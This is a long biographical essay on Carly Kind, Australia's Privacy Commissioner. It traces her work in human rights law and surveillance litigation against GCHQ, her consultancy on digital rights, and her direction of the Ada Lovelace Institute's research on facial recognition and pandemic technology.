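# Carly Kind: from human rights lawyer to Australian Privacy Commissioner

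## Legal training, United Nations work and Privacy International, to 2014

Carly Kind is an Australian human rights lawyer who has been Australia's Privacy Commissioner since 26 February 2024. She worked in the United Nations human rights system until about 2012, then joined Privacy International, a London-based non-governmental organisation that campaigns and litigates against unlawful surveillance and misuse of data. She became its legal director. From 2015 to 2019 she was an independent consultant on technology and human rights. In 2019 she became the first director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research institute on the social effects of data and AI that the Nuffield Foundation had established in 2018. She stayed there until she returned to Australia to become commissioner. The dates from 2015 onward come from *Freedom of Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner appointments*,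 in which the then Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, announced her appointment.

### Privacy and data protection

Her career has involved two bodies of law that are easily confused. One is the human right to privacy, set out in international treaties, which protects people from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their private life and communications. In Europe the main text is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with this right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed aim, such as national security. A privacy case against a government therefore usually depends on whether a proper law authorised the intrusion and whether the intrusion went further than its aim required.

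Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use, share and secure information about people. It applies to companies as well as public bodies, and its duties last as long as an organisation has the data, whether or not anyone can show an intrusion. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2014), the British court that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, recorded that each agency had to respect Article 8 and was also a "data controller" under the UK's Data Protection Act 1998. A minister could exempt the agencies from much of that Act by certificate, but they still had to keep personal data secure and delete it once they no longer needed it.

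In a 2016 interview in the Green European Journal, Kind said that European states were strengthening people's protection against companies while widening the surveillance powers of their own security services.

### From Brisbane to the United Nations

Kind's work from these years appears under the name Carly Nyst. *Straight-shooting Australian enforcer wants to put privacy on the map* (Cropp, 2024), a profile based on an interview with her, gives Nyst as her birth name. Her biographies under the two names also match. Just Security's *Carly Nyst* and *Carly Kind*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, both list the London School of Economics, the University of Queensland and the legal directorship of Privacy International. According to the IAPP, she has a Bachelor of Laws and an honours degree in international relations from Queensland, and a master's in international relations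 from the London School of Economics. She also has a Graduate Diploma in Legal Practice, the kind of practical course that Australian law graduates take before admission as lawyers.

Her first job was at a small Brisbane firm run by the activist lawyer Andrew Boe, where she worked in criminal and administrative law and on several Indigenous matters. Cropp writes that these included the coronial inquest into an Aboriginal man's death in custody on Palm Island, Queensland. In an interview published by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2024), the federal regulator for privacy and freedom of information, Kind said that she could feel the effect of this work on individual people but "struggled with the inability to effect structural change". She also told Cropp that she left because Australia had no human rights act and she found its legal system restrictive. She went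 to Switzerland to work for the UN.

Kind traces her interest in privacy to the war on terror and to her family. Her early career coincided with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and their aftermath, and she told the OAIC's interviewer that she came to privacy through concern about surveillance powers and other measures that governments justified as counter-terrorism. Her grandfather fought in the French resistance, and her father, a criminal defence lawyer on Queensland's Gold Coast, passed on stories of fascism and unaccountable state power, as well as his own views about the McCarthy era in the United States. She calls the result an "anti-authoritarian world view". She says it was only later, among privacy advocates in Britain and the United States, that she came to see privacy as a right that other rights, such as free expression and self-determination, depend on.

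Kind gave this account two decades later, as a new regulator introducing herself to the legal profession. Nothing in the record contradicts it, though her first substantial publication was about poverty.

Integrity20's *Carly Nyst*, a speaker's biography from her time at Privacy International, lists work for the UN human rights office, Amnesty International and the International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute, and a visiting scholarship at Columbia Law School. It also describes her as a former legal adviser to the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council to report on that subject. Magdalena Sepúlveda of Chile held the post from 2008, and in 2012 Finland's foreign ministry published a 72-page booklet that the two women wrote together.

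*The Human Rights Approach to Social Protection*, a booklet by Sepúlveda and Nyst, covers state support such as cash transfers, pensions and child benefits. International agencies had very quickly taken up the idea of a guaranteed minimum of such support, but Sepúlveda and Nyst object that the discussion had left out human rights. They argue that states that have ratified human rights treaties are legally obliged to provide social security, and that this obligation covers how a programme runs as well as what it pays out. A cash transfer scheme could therefore raise incomes and still fall short if, for example, it left out people who could not reach the office, attached conditions that undermined recipients' rights, or gave rejected applicants nowhere to complain. Sepúlveda and Nyst ask for a basis in legislation, equal treatment, public information about the rules, participation by recipients,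 and a working complaints procedure. They also make the practical argument that programmes built this way are harder to corrupt and more likely to last.

It is hard to tell how much of this is Kind's own thinking, because the booklet condenses five of Sepúlveda's reports to the UN and findings from her visits to seven countries, and its cover lists Nyst as Sepúlveda's assistant. Still, the demand that people be able to know the rules a state applies to them, and to challenge their use, appeared again two years later in a very different setting.

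### Privacy International

Kind was at Privacy International by July 2012, earlier than the 2014 start date Cropp gives. That month the research archive SSRN posted the poverty booklet, listed under Sepulveda Carmona, Nyst and Hautala (2012), with Privacy International as Nyst's affiliation. She was the organisation's Head of International Advocacy in mid-2013 and its Legal Director by December 2014. It is less clear when she left. According to the introduction to the Green European Journal interview, she stayed until the end of 2015, but Dreyfus says she was consulting from 2015. She has said she was a consultant for "almost five years" before the Ada Lovelace Institute, which fits a departure in late 2014 or early 2015 much better.

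Part of her work at Privacy International followed directly from her UN work. She and Kevin Donovan, a researcher at the University of Cape Town, wrote a Slate article, excerpted by Privacy International, about the enthusiasm for biometric identification as a technological fix for poverty. Aid agencies and governments that register the poor by fingerprint or iris scan build databases about people with little power to refuse, so social protection also raises questions of data protection. As Legal Director, she led the organisation's dealings with humanitarian agencies and international human rights bodies, according to Common Dreams' *Carly Nyst*.

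Those bodies were paying attention by then because Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked documents that newspapers began to report on in June 2013. Kind said in 2016 that before the leaks people in her field had thought Western protections "miles ahead" of those in the developing world, and that she would no longer be so naive. She wrote newspaper commentary on the disclosures and, with her colleague Anna Crowe, a chapter on the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, for the GISWatch (2014) yearbook. She also addressed the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. Her father, Chris Nyst, reported in *Carly Nyst Addresses UN Human Rights Council* that she asked governments to be more honest about their surveillance and called for independent legal oversight by people who understand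 the technology.

### The challenge to GCHQ

Kind has said that she led Privacy International's strategic litigation, which are court cases chosen to change law or practice beyond the parties involved. The best documented of these cases is the challenge to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

Privacy International filed the claim in July 2013. One ground concerned Prism, an NSA programme that obtained data from companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. GCHQ could receive some of that material, and Privacy International (2013) argued that no public legal framework governed GCHQ's access, so the interference with privacy could not be "in accordance with the law". The other ground concerned Tempora, GCHQ's reported tapping of the undersea fibre-optic cables that land in Britain. Privacy International argued that collecting everyone's traffic indiscriminately could not be necessary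 or proportionate.

Privacy International had wanted to bring the Prism claim in public, in the ordinary Administrative Court. Government lawyers objected that only the Investigatory Powers Tribunal could hear it. Kind, still in her advocacy post, criticised this arrangement in the Guardian, writing that to challenge secret surveillance "one must apply to a secret tribunal". Other organisations, including Liberty, Amnesty International, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Pakistani group Bytes for All, brought their own claims, and the tribunal heard them together.

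The government would neither confirm nor deny that Tempora existed, and a case would normally fail for lack of evidence in those circumstances. The tribunal therefore proceeded on assumed facts. It supposed that the NSA might have obtained the claimants' communications and passed them to the British agencies, and asked whether the law governing such a transfer was adequate. The claimants did not have to prove that anyone had spied on them, but the tribunal could rule only on the legal regime, not on what GCHQ had actually done.

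The public hearing ran from 14 to 18 July 2014. A one-day closed hearing followed without the claimants, where barristers appointed to assist the tribunal made points on their behalf. The judges used the closed hearing to read the agencies' internal rules, which the government's barrister had described as "below the waterline", and to consider whether any could be made public. The agencies agreed to release some.

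The rules on foreign intelligence were two paragraphs long. According to Natasha Simonsen's summary in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law* (2015), the agencies would ask a foreign government for unanalysed intercepted communications either when a British warrant already existed but could not produce the material, or when there was no warrant and the request did not amount to "deliberate circumvention" of British interception law. In both cases, the request had to be necessary and proportionate.

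On 5 December 2014 the tribunal ruled for the government on almost everything. It found that the Prism arrangements were lawful as they now stood, and so was the system of warrants under which GCHQ could intercept cable traffic in bulk. It also rejected an argument that the system discriminated unlawfully by giving people in Britain more protection than people abroad. It did set some limits, including that the agencies may never get another state to do what they could not lawfully do themselves. The tribunal had found the Prism arrangements lawful partly because the public could now read two paragraphs about them, and it left open whether they had been lawful before that.

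On 6 February 2015, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2015) declared that the regime for receiving communications of people in the UK from the US authorities had contravened Articles 8 or 10 of the Convention before the disclosures, but now complied. Article 10 protects freedom of expression. This was the tribunal's first ruling against an intelligence agency since its creation in 2000.

GCHQ called the matter a "discrete and purely historical issue", according to New Law Journal's *Surveillance under scrutiny* (2015), and told the Associated Press, in *Tribunal says UK spies' Internet surveillance was unlawful* (2015), that the ruling "does not require GCHQ to change what it does". That is an accurate reading of the order. Privacy International's *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, says UK surveillance tribunal* said that the agencies had acted unlawfully in accessing millions of people's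 communications. This goes further than the ruling, which was a declaration about a legal regime on assumed facts.

The claimants won a declaration about the past and the publication of some rules. They lost on bulk interception and on the future of intelligence sharing, and planned to take both to the European Court of Human Rights. Simonsen, an Oxford law lecturer, called it a "hollow victury". She objected that the European Court requires a basis in domestic law that people can consult and whose consequences they can foresee, whereas the tribunal accepted internal "arrangements" with enough public signposts to them. The tribunal held that national security allows for less public detail, and said it had read the hidden rules and found them adequate, which leaves the public to take much on trust. Paul Bernal, in *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, gives the claimants more credit, arguing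 that the rules would have stayed secret without Snowden's leaks and the lawsuit.

Kind's documented role in the case was smaller than her later title of Legal Director suggests. She did not yet hold that post when the claim was filed, and outside barristers argued it, instructed by the London solicitors Bhatt Murphy. She did publicly state the organisation's position on the day of the December judgment. In Privacy International's *Investigatory Powers Tribunal rules GCHQ mass surveillance programme TEMPORA is legal*, she argued that rules disclosed only because of a court case could not make GCHQ's actions lawful. The tribunal "must find that secret law is not law", she said, and should at least rule that all British access to Prism up to that day had been unlawful. Two months later the tribunal adopted something close to this fallback position and rejected her broader argument. By then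 Eric King, the organisation's deputy director, was its spokesman on the case. In June 2015, when Kind was working as a consultant by Dreyfus's dates, the tribunal also found that GCHQ had breached the Article 8 rights of two of the ten claimants, as New Law Journal's *Human rights* (2015) reports.

Cropp writes that the case ultimately led to an overhaul of the entire UK surveillance framework. It was probably one of several causes, since Bernal places it alongside three major reviews of surveillance law and a High Court ruling that overturned a newer surveillance statute. In 2016, with the Investigatory Powers Bill before Parliament, Kind called the experience of the overhaul disappointing, "if not soul-destroying", because the bill wrote into law the practices that campaigners had objected to. But she thought it would eventually serve human rights, since people can hold a government to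 account for powers they can read about. In 2024 she told Cropp that the litigation had shown her "the power of law to change the way rights are protected".

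## Independent consultant on digital rights, 2015 to 2019

After Privacy International, Kind worked for herself. Dreyfus describes her clients between 2015 and 2019 as human rights organisations, trusts and foundations, international organisations and companies. She still published as Carly Nyst, and those few texts are the best guide to her thinking in these years, because much of her client work is hard to trace.

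### Clients and projects

Kind listed her consulting projects in a 2024 interview for the Communications Law Bulletin, which the OAIC also published. She worked on data protection rules for UN agencies in West Africa, wrote papers on encryption and hacking for large human rights organisations, and drew up data ethics guidelines for telecoms companies. She also spent almost two years as a consultant to the European Commission, promoting data protection frameworks in Asia and Latin America. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, she was leading that project in 2019, and had also advised UNICEF and the Council of Europe and worked with technology companies on digital ethics and "fake news". iTnews' *Government names reinstated privacy commissioner* adds Amnesty International and the W3C, the consortium that develops technical standards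 for the web, to the list.

Kind worked in parts of West Africa where, she said in 2016, biometrics and mobile money were spreading with poor regulation or none. UN agencies are generally immune from national law, so an agency's internal rules may be the main protection for the people it registers. Kind returned to the subject in March 2018 with *Biometrics in the Humanitarian Sector*, a report for Oxfam and the Engine Room that she co-wrote with Zara Rahman and Paola Verhaert. GAHI, a humanitarian innovation alliance, cites the report in its guidance on good practice.

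Before she joined the Commission's project, she had explained the reasoning behind projects like it. In the 2016 interview in the Green European Journal, she said that European data protection law was spreading for economic reasons. Her example was the Philippines, which she said adopted laws as strong as Europe's because European companies wanted to send data there. The Commission was therefore promoting laws that countries already had a trade reason to adopt, so it is very difficult to credit any particular country's law to her project.

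Her papers on encryption and hacking are difficult to identify. Amnesty International's *Encryption*, a 2016 briefing issued in the organisation's name, fits her description of this work. It also explains the same three forms of encryption as a paper she drafted for UNICEF a year later. But these are standard categories, so the resemblance doesn't establish that she wrote the briefing. Even if the text of the telecoms guidelines were confirmed as hers, it would not show whether a company had followed her advice.

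### Law and technology after Snowden

Kind gave the broadest statement of her views from this period in the 2016 interview, which openDemocracy published first and the Green European Journal ran that November as *After Snowden, Can Technology Save our Digital Liberties?* She said she had always treated law as the tool for protecting digital rights, but increasingly thought technology could provide some of the solutions.

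Her main example was end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys to a message, so neither the company that carries it nor anyone who intercepts it can read it. WhatsApp had recently extended this protection to hundreds of millions of people, and Kind expected surveillance systems to become less effective as encryption became standard.

She also predicted that governments would not pass laws requiring backdoors, deliberate weaknesses that let the authorities read encrypted data. She reasoned that every government needs secure banks and infrastructure, and that a backdoor would weaken security for everyone. She was more worried about agencies hacking their way around encryption, as in the FBI's dispute with Apple. Her prediction assumed that governments would put their shared interest in security first, but in the same interview she described British politicians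 using the Paris and Brussels attacks to argue for the ability to break encryption.

Kind did not think technology was enough, particularly where there was money to be made from people's data. She thought law still had to restrain power, though it was slow. The European Union had taken five years to negotiate its new data protection regulation, which she thought might be out of date in another five. She had no full solution to this, but she wanted politicians, lawyers and judges to understand technology better, and engineers to understand how their design choices affected human rights. She cited bitcoin as a hopeful example because it offered anonymity and privacy. This overstated how private bitcoin is, since it records transactions on a public ledger and investigators can often link them to people.

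Kind wanted judges to approve surveillance warrants in advance. Many politicians preferred to talk about oversight after the event, which left the powers unchanged. She said the officials who authorised surveillance mainly asked whether it was cost-effective, whereas a judge would find it hard to call the intrusion proportionate if a warrant covered a whole town. She added that she might not hold this view in every country.

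She also warned about cybercrime laws, which several Middle Eastern countries had used to restrict online criticism of the government. She called Pakistan's draft law a "Trojan Horse" for surveillance. The warning was a theme of *Travel Guide to the Digital World* (Nyst, 2016), a guide to cybersecurity policy that she wrote for human rights defenders. She pointed out that people used the word "cybersecurity" for anything from malware that blacks out a city to an online comment insulting a political leader. Because the term has no agreed definition, whoever defines it can decide what a government may do in its name.

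Kind responded by dividing the field by purpose. Information security covers technical and legal standards against unauthorised access. Cybercrime policy covers the detection and investigation of offences, and includes surveillance powers and restrictions on content. Cyber conflict policy concerns attacks by or against states. This division lets a campaigner support better security standards and still oppose a surveillance power that a government has introduced under the heading of cybersecurity. But Kind thought civil society was arguably the least active group in cybersecurity policy, because it lacked money and technical knowledge and many of the forums were closed.

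### Children's privacy

Kind's work for UNICEF dealt with a harder case, because the danger governments cite is the sexual abuse of children. *Privacy, Protection of Personal Information and Reputation Rights* (Nyst, 2017) is a discussion paper on what companies and states owe children online. She prepared the first draft and UNICEF staff managed the series, so the final wording may not all be hers.

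The argument begins with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives children their own right to privacy. Children need more protection than adults in some ways. For instance, companies obtain consent through long terms and conditions, which a child is even less likely to understand. But children also have a weaker claim to be left alone in some respects, since they need supervision and medical care that they may not fully appreciate. The paper reconciles these points through "evolving capacities", the idea that children should gain more control as they mature. Software that lets parents monitor browsing may suit a young child, but it is harder to justify for an adolescent who wants to read about sexuality, politics or religion. It can also cut off help for a child whose parents are the threat.

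Child protection measures can endanger children's privacy. Child protection is the reason governments most often give for making companies retain communications records, yet these laws cover every user, and today's children will build up nearly a lifetime of records. Encryption and anonymity shield children from criminals and commercial tracking, but they also help abusers avoid the police. The paper acknowledges this and still opposes blanket retention and restrictions on encryption. It recommends that governments request data only with a judge's authorisation, on reasonable suspicion and for a narrow target. It accepts police use of facial recognition on images of abuse, provided that the system collects and keeps as little data as possible, but not commercial use of the technology on children.

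The main recommendation for companies is to collect as little information about children as possible. They should not gather or store it for behavioural advertising, which targets adverts using a person's past activity. They should also make children's profiles private by default, seek consent for each use of their data, and give children a simple way to ask for harmful material to be removed.

The paper is weakest on age. A company can't give children special protection without some idea of which users are children, and the paper concedes that age checks would involve collecting personal information. It also asks companies not to make users verify their identities unless the law requires it. The paper leaves unclear how a company should do both, and Kind would face the problem again as commissioner, with Australia's children's privacy code. UNICEF's *Tools and resources* page still lists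 the paper, but that isn't evidence that any company changed its practice because of it.

### State-sponsored trolling

Most of Kind's earlier work concerned governments that watched people or restricted what they could say. In 2018 she studied governments that silenced critics by encouraging others to harass them online. *State-Sponsored Trolling* (Nyst and Monaco, 2018) examined such campaigns in seven countries, including the United States. Her co-author, Nick Monaco, was a researcher affiliated with Oxford University. The Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, published the paper.

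Nyst and Monaco argued that states were spreading so much propaganda and abuse online that they no longer needed to block websites or arrest their authors to suppress criticism. Ponemon Sullivan Report's *The newest, most devastating cyber-weapon* (2018) quotes their phrase for this, "speech itself as a censorial weapon". The methods included death and rape threats, accusations of treason, automated accounts and hacking, according to *New reports highlight IPI research on state-sponsored trolling* by the International Press Institute, a network of editors and journalists that had cooperated on the research.

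The study complicates Kind's suggestion in the 2016 interview that the sheer volume of speech online could drown out some hateful statements, because the governments it examined were using that volume to drown out journalists and other critics. Bershidsky (2018) argued in *Politicised trolling is worse than fake news* that this was a more serious abuse than disinformation, because rational people can resist propaganda but nobody is immune to mass personal attacks.

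These campaigns are also hard to attribute to a government. In a remark that Boing Boing reprinted from Bloomberg, Kind said it was "hard to distinguish" a manufactured attack from a popular uprising of opinion against the target. This matters legally because human rights law mainly binds states, so a victim needs some evidence that a state was responsible. As part of its answer, the report held technology companies responsible for curbing such campaigns. But this gives companies more power over speech, which by 2018 they were exercising through automated systems.

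### The 2018 UN report on AI and expression

Those systems were one subject of Kind's earliest documented work on AI policy. David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, submitted *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Kaye, 2018, A/73/348) to the General Assembly on 29 August 2018. The report became public in October, according to *UN Special Rapporteur analyses AI's impact on human rights* (2018) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

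The Nuffield Foundation says that Kind advised Kaye on the report. Kaye himself credits her with more, thanking Carly Nyst and Amos Toh in his acknowledgement for "essential research and drafting". The report and its conclusions are still Kaye's, and there is no way to tell which passages she drafted.

Kaye used the term AI broadly, to include the systems that rank search results and filter social media. His main concern was that these systems shape what people see and say online, usually without their knowing how. Ranking by engagement can push important political stories out of sight and reward people who use automated accounts to gain attention. Targeting had let advertisers hide job and housing adverts from older workers, women or ethnic minorities. The moderation systems of the time could not judge irony or cultural context, and companies were likely to remove too much because they had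 little to lose by doing so. Instagram's filter had treated "Mexican" as a slur because its training data associated the word with "illegal".

Kaye then applied the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties. The covenant's test for restricting expression is close to the European Convention's Article 8 test for restricting privacy, but the covenant allows no restriction on the right to hold an opinion. No public interest could therefore justify a ranking system that interfered with people's ability to form opinions. Kaye raised this possibility but did not say that it had happened. Newspapers and advertisers have always tried to influence opinion, and there was almost no case law on when influence becomes interference.

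He was more definite about remedies. People can't challenge a decision if they don't know a system made it, and even an expert may be unable to explain the result. Some companies were also automating complaint handling, which could leave a person with no human to appeal to.

Kaye asked states to consult the public and assess the effects on human rights before buying or using an AI system, and to have outside experts audit it regularly. He also asked them to apply data protection law to AI, consider requiring companies to carry out assessments and audits, and keep the market competitive. No state had yet proposed a comprehensive AI law, and he feared that one would be too strict or too loose for a changing field. He thought rules for particular sectors might work better. He insisted that ethics codes could not replace human rights law, and criticised a UK House of Lords committee for publishing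 a 200-page report on AI that never mentioned human rights.

Kaye thought companies should tell users where AI selects or removes content, and publish figures on how often users contest removals and how often they succeed. He also thought companies should test the data and the results for discrimination, have people review complaints, and make all their AI code auditable. Companies had objected that audits would expose trade secrets. Kaye answered that inspectors could work in confidence, as regulators in Australia and New Zealand already did with the algorithms in gambling machines. He accepted that audits might be difficult to carry out.

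A Special Rapporteur can recommend such measures but can't impose them. The Nuffield Foundation called the report a "watershed" when it announced Kind's appointment in 2019, but the foundation was her new employer and didn't name any law or company policy that the report had changed.

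## First director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, 2019 to 2024

Kind became the first director of the Ada Lovelace Institute on 15 July 2019. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on social policy, had established the institute in 2018 and committed £5 million to it over five years. Its partners included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, a trade body for technology companies. Nuffield Foundation's *Sir Alan Wilson appointed Executive Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* shows that the foundation named a chair before it had a director. Some descriptions wrongly say that Kind founded the institute. Some of the confusion may come from Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, which dates the launch to 2019, the year she joined.

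The Nuffield Foundation hired Kind to build an executive team, develop the institute's research and policy priorities, and find partners. When her appointment was announced, she called the ethical governance of data and AI "the most pressing challenge to individual rights and societal values". She also saw cause for great optimism in the technology's potential to tackle inequality, disease and climate change. The institute, which calls itself a "research and deliberative body", publishes research and brings members of the public together to discuss policy. It has no legal powers. Its board came to include a chief superintendent from West Midlands Police, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Four new board members appointed to Ada Lovelace Institute*.

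### The survey on facial recognition

The institute worked on biometrics for three years, focusing on facial recognition. Police in London and South Wales had been trialling live facial recognition, which scans the faces of people passing a camera and compares them with a watchlist. In 2019 the institute called for a moratorium until the country had worked out the conditions for responsible use.

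That September the Ada Lovelace Institute published the results of a national survey, *Beyond face value* (2019). YouGov questioned 4,109 people aged 16 and over online between 12 and 16 July. The fieldwork began three days before Kind started as director, so she can't have had much to do with the survey's design.

Support depended on who would use the technology and why. With appropriate safeguards, 70% would let the police use it in criminal investigations, but only 49% in day-to-day policing. Just 7% supported its use by supermarkets to track shoppers, and 4% its use by employers to assess job applicants' mood and personality. Half thought companies should pause sales to the police to allow time for public consultation, but 65% opposed a government ban on police use.

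Many of these opinions rested on little knowledge. Only 53% of respondents said they knew anything about the technology, and the survey did not specify the safeguards, as Kind noted in *Beyond Face Value*, her slides for a Council of Europe talk. The sample also included only 236 people from ethnic minorities, although facial recognition tended to make more mistakes with their faces. They were less comfortable with police use than the public as a whole (61% compared with 67%).

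The institute concluded that the police did not have unconditional public support. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, later cited the same survey's 70% figure as a sign of high public support in *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*. Both readings are fair, but that figure covers criminal investigations, not the scanning of crowds.

### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

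The survey could not show what people would think once they knew more. The institute therefore set up a Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which 50 members of the public spent 60 hours in workshops between February and October 2020. *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) reports that a recruitment agency found people around Bristol and Manchester who differed in age, ethnicity, disability, social background and attitudes to data, and that the organisers paid them for their time. The members questioned police strategists, technology developers, regulators and campaigners, then discussed the evidence in groups. The pandemic interrupted the workshops in March, and they resumed online in September.

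The institute also convened separate groups of people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people. These groups suggested topics before the main workshops and commented on the findings afterwards.

Council members wrote their recommendations in small groups, and Peppin warns against treating them as a consensus. Several recommendations were for new laws with real penalties and for an independent body to oversee the technology. One was to avoid any large-scale rollout until such laws were in place. Views on policing were mixed. One group thought scanning crowds outside a railway station seemed acceptable, but objected to body-worn cameras because of their disproportionate effect on Black people and other ethnic minorities. Members also wanted a choice about whether companies could use their biometric data, though some recognised that criminals would opt out of police systems.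 One group asked for 99% accuracy in police systems and another for 100%, which no system is likely to achieve.

The institute could be suspected of steering the result, because it had called for a moratorium before it convened the council, and it researched the material and the speakers. There were some checks against this. The institute's project page, *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council*, lists an oversight group that included the Metropolitan Police's head of intelligence and an official from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Zara Rahman, Kind's co-author on the Oxfam biometrics report, was also a member. The council's recommendations did not include a permanent ban.

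The ICO returned to the council in November 2022 to ask members for their views on its proposed approach to regulating biometric data, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public*.

### The Ryder Review

In July 2019 a House of Commons committee called for an independent review of the use and retention of biometric data. The government had not responded six months later, so the institute commissioned one from the barrister Matthew Ryder. In *The Ryder Review*, Ryder (2022) thanks Kind and her colleagues for supporting the work "without ever seeking to direct it". The conclusions are therefore his, but the institute decided to commission the review while Kind was director.

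Ryder feared the UK would repeat a mistake it had made with DNA. In 2001 Parliament allowed the police to keep DNA and fingerprints almost indefinitely, after a sample they should have destroyed led them to a rapist. Within a few years the UK had the world's largest DNA database, which included people who had never been charged with an offence and overrepresented young Black men. British courts saw little wrong with this. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK in 2008, and Parliament changed the law in 2012.

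In a more recent case, decided in August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, who, supported by the campaign group Liberty, had challenged South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. According to Computer Weekly, the court found that the force had breached Article 8, had not properly assessed the risks to personal data, and had not met its legal duty to consider whether its practices might discriminate.

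Ryder made ten recommendations. The main one was for a new law on biometrics, covering companies as well as public bodies. It would apply to systems that categorise people, for example by age or emotion, as well as those that identify them, because both can intrude on people's rights. Ryder also wanted a binding code of practice for live facial recognition, and a suspension of its use in public until the law and the code were ready. A national ethics board would publish its advice, and a public authority that rejected the advice would have to explain why before going ahead. The review was weaker on companies, few of which engaged with it, and Ryder recommended further research on their use of biometrics.

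The Ada Lovelace Institute published its own policy report, *Countermeasures*, the same month. It argued that fixing the technical problems would not make biometrics safe, because police could still use an accurate system to over-police marginalised communities. Kind had made a similar point in her Council of Europe slides, writing that a focus on accuracy and bias obscured "more fundamental societal impacts".

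### UK law on facial recognition in 2026

The police continued to use live facial recognition. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the Metropolitan Police's system matched a Black community worker, Shaun Thompson, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, later challenged the force's policy in court.

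Thompson and Carlo lost their case on 21 April 2026. The High Court's judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) addressed much the same question as Kind's GCHQ case, which was whether the rules were clear enough for an intrusion on privacy to be "in accordance with the law". The force's policy, adopted in September 2024, allows live facial recognition in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as major events, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a proportionality assessment before each deployment. The judges held that these limits fixed the defects the Court of Appeal had found in South Wales.

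The judgment weakens the case that police need a new statute before they can lawfully use the technology. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reports that in 2025, after Kind had left, the institute argued that such deployments might not be lawful. But the judgment covers only one force's policy. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached equality law, so the court did not settle either point. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal was coming.

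On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new statutory framework for the use of biometrics by police and other public bodies, after a consultation that closed in February. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an independent watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Police and businesses will have separate legal codes, and police technologies will have to pass independent tests for bias.

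Much of this resembles what Ryder asked for four years earlier. The main exception is the suspension. The government has instead spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans, and it points to a pilot in Croydon, south London, that led to 173 arrests while overall crime fell by 10.5% on the previous year. A comparison with a single earlier year can't show that the cameras caused the fall.

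It is hard to say how much credit the institute deserves for the planned law, because the Court of Appeal had found fundamental deficiencies in the legal framework and several commissioners had called the existing law out of date. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police biometrics in England and Wales, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, how it would bind companies, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The bill had not reached Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

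### Pandemic technology

COVID-19 gave governments a new reason to collect data about people's health and contacts. In April 2020 the institute reviewed the evidence on contact-tracing apps, which warn people whose phones have been near an infected person's. It found too little evidence to justify an immediate national launch, and asked for legislation and independent oversight first. The government went ahead with a trial of an app that sent data to a central database, but abandoned it in June. The app it launched in the autumn used a less intrusive system from Apple and Google, which keeps the record of contacts on people's own phones. The government never passed the dedicated law that the institute wanted.

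In August 2020 Kind harshly criticised the ethics board that had overseen the abandoned app, calling the episode "the death knell for toothless ethical figureheads". She credited Apple and Google's system with stopping dozens of governments from launching invasive apps. This was good for privacy, but it meant that two companies had decided what elected governments could build, an awkward result given her concern about the power of technology companies.

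The institute also argued, in one of its reports on the pandemic, that developers of tools such as digital health credentials should consult the public from the start and could not dismiss people's concerns as uninformed, according to Biometric Update's *UK report sees no sure biometric success with COVID*. Responses from the Citizens' Biometrics Council were some evidence for this. Some members readily accepted contact tracing because they could see that it protected people, but one group was not fully comfortable with immunity passports.

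### Kind on "ethical AI"

Kind set out her views most fully in an August 2020 VentureBeat essay, *The term ethical AI is finally starting to mean something*. She described three waves of work on the ethics of AI. The first, led by philosophers, produced 74 sets of principles between 2016 and 2019. Kind thought these were usually too general to help with a particular use of AI. They also favoured ethics over law, which left the movement open to the charge that technology companies were using it to avoid regulation.

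Computer scientists then looked for technical ways to make AI treat people more fairly. They had good evidence of a problem. The Gender Shades study, for example, had found that facial recognition software from Microsoft and IBM made more errors on women and people of colour. But Kind objected that people taking this approach asked only whether a system worked, never whether it should be used at all. She quoted the legal scholar Julia Powles, who warned that correcting a biased dataset can help perfect "vast instruments of surveillance and classification".

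Kind argued that a new wave concerned with power and justice had superseded both approaches. Its supporters used litigation, protest and campaigns for bans, as well as practical tools for auditing AI. As recent evidence, she noted that a Dutch court had shut down an algorithmic fraud detection system, the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police, and a UK department had stopped using AI to sort visa applications. She also noted that school students had protested after an algorithm downgraded their exam marks, and that Amazon and IBM had paused sales of facial recognition.

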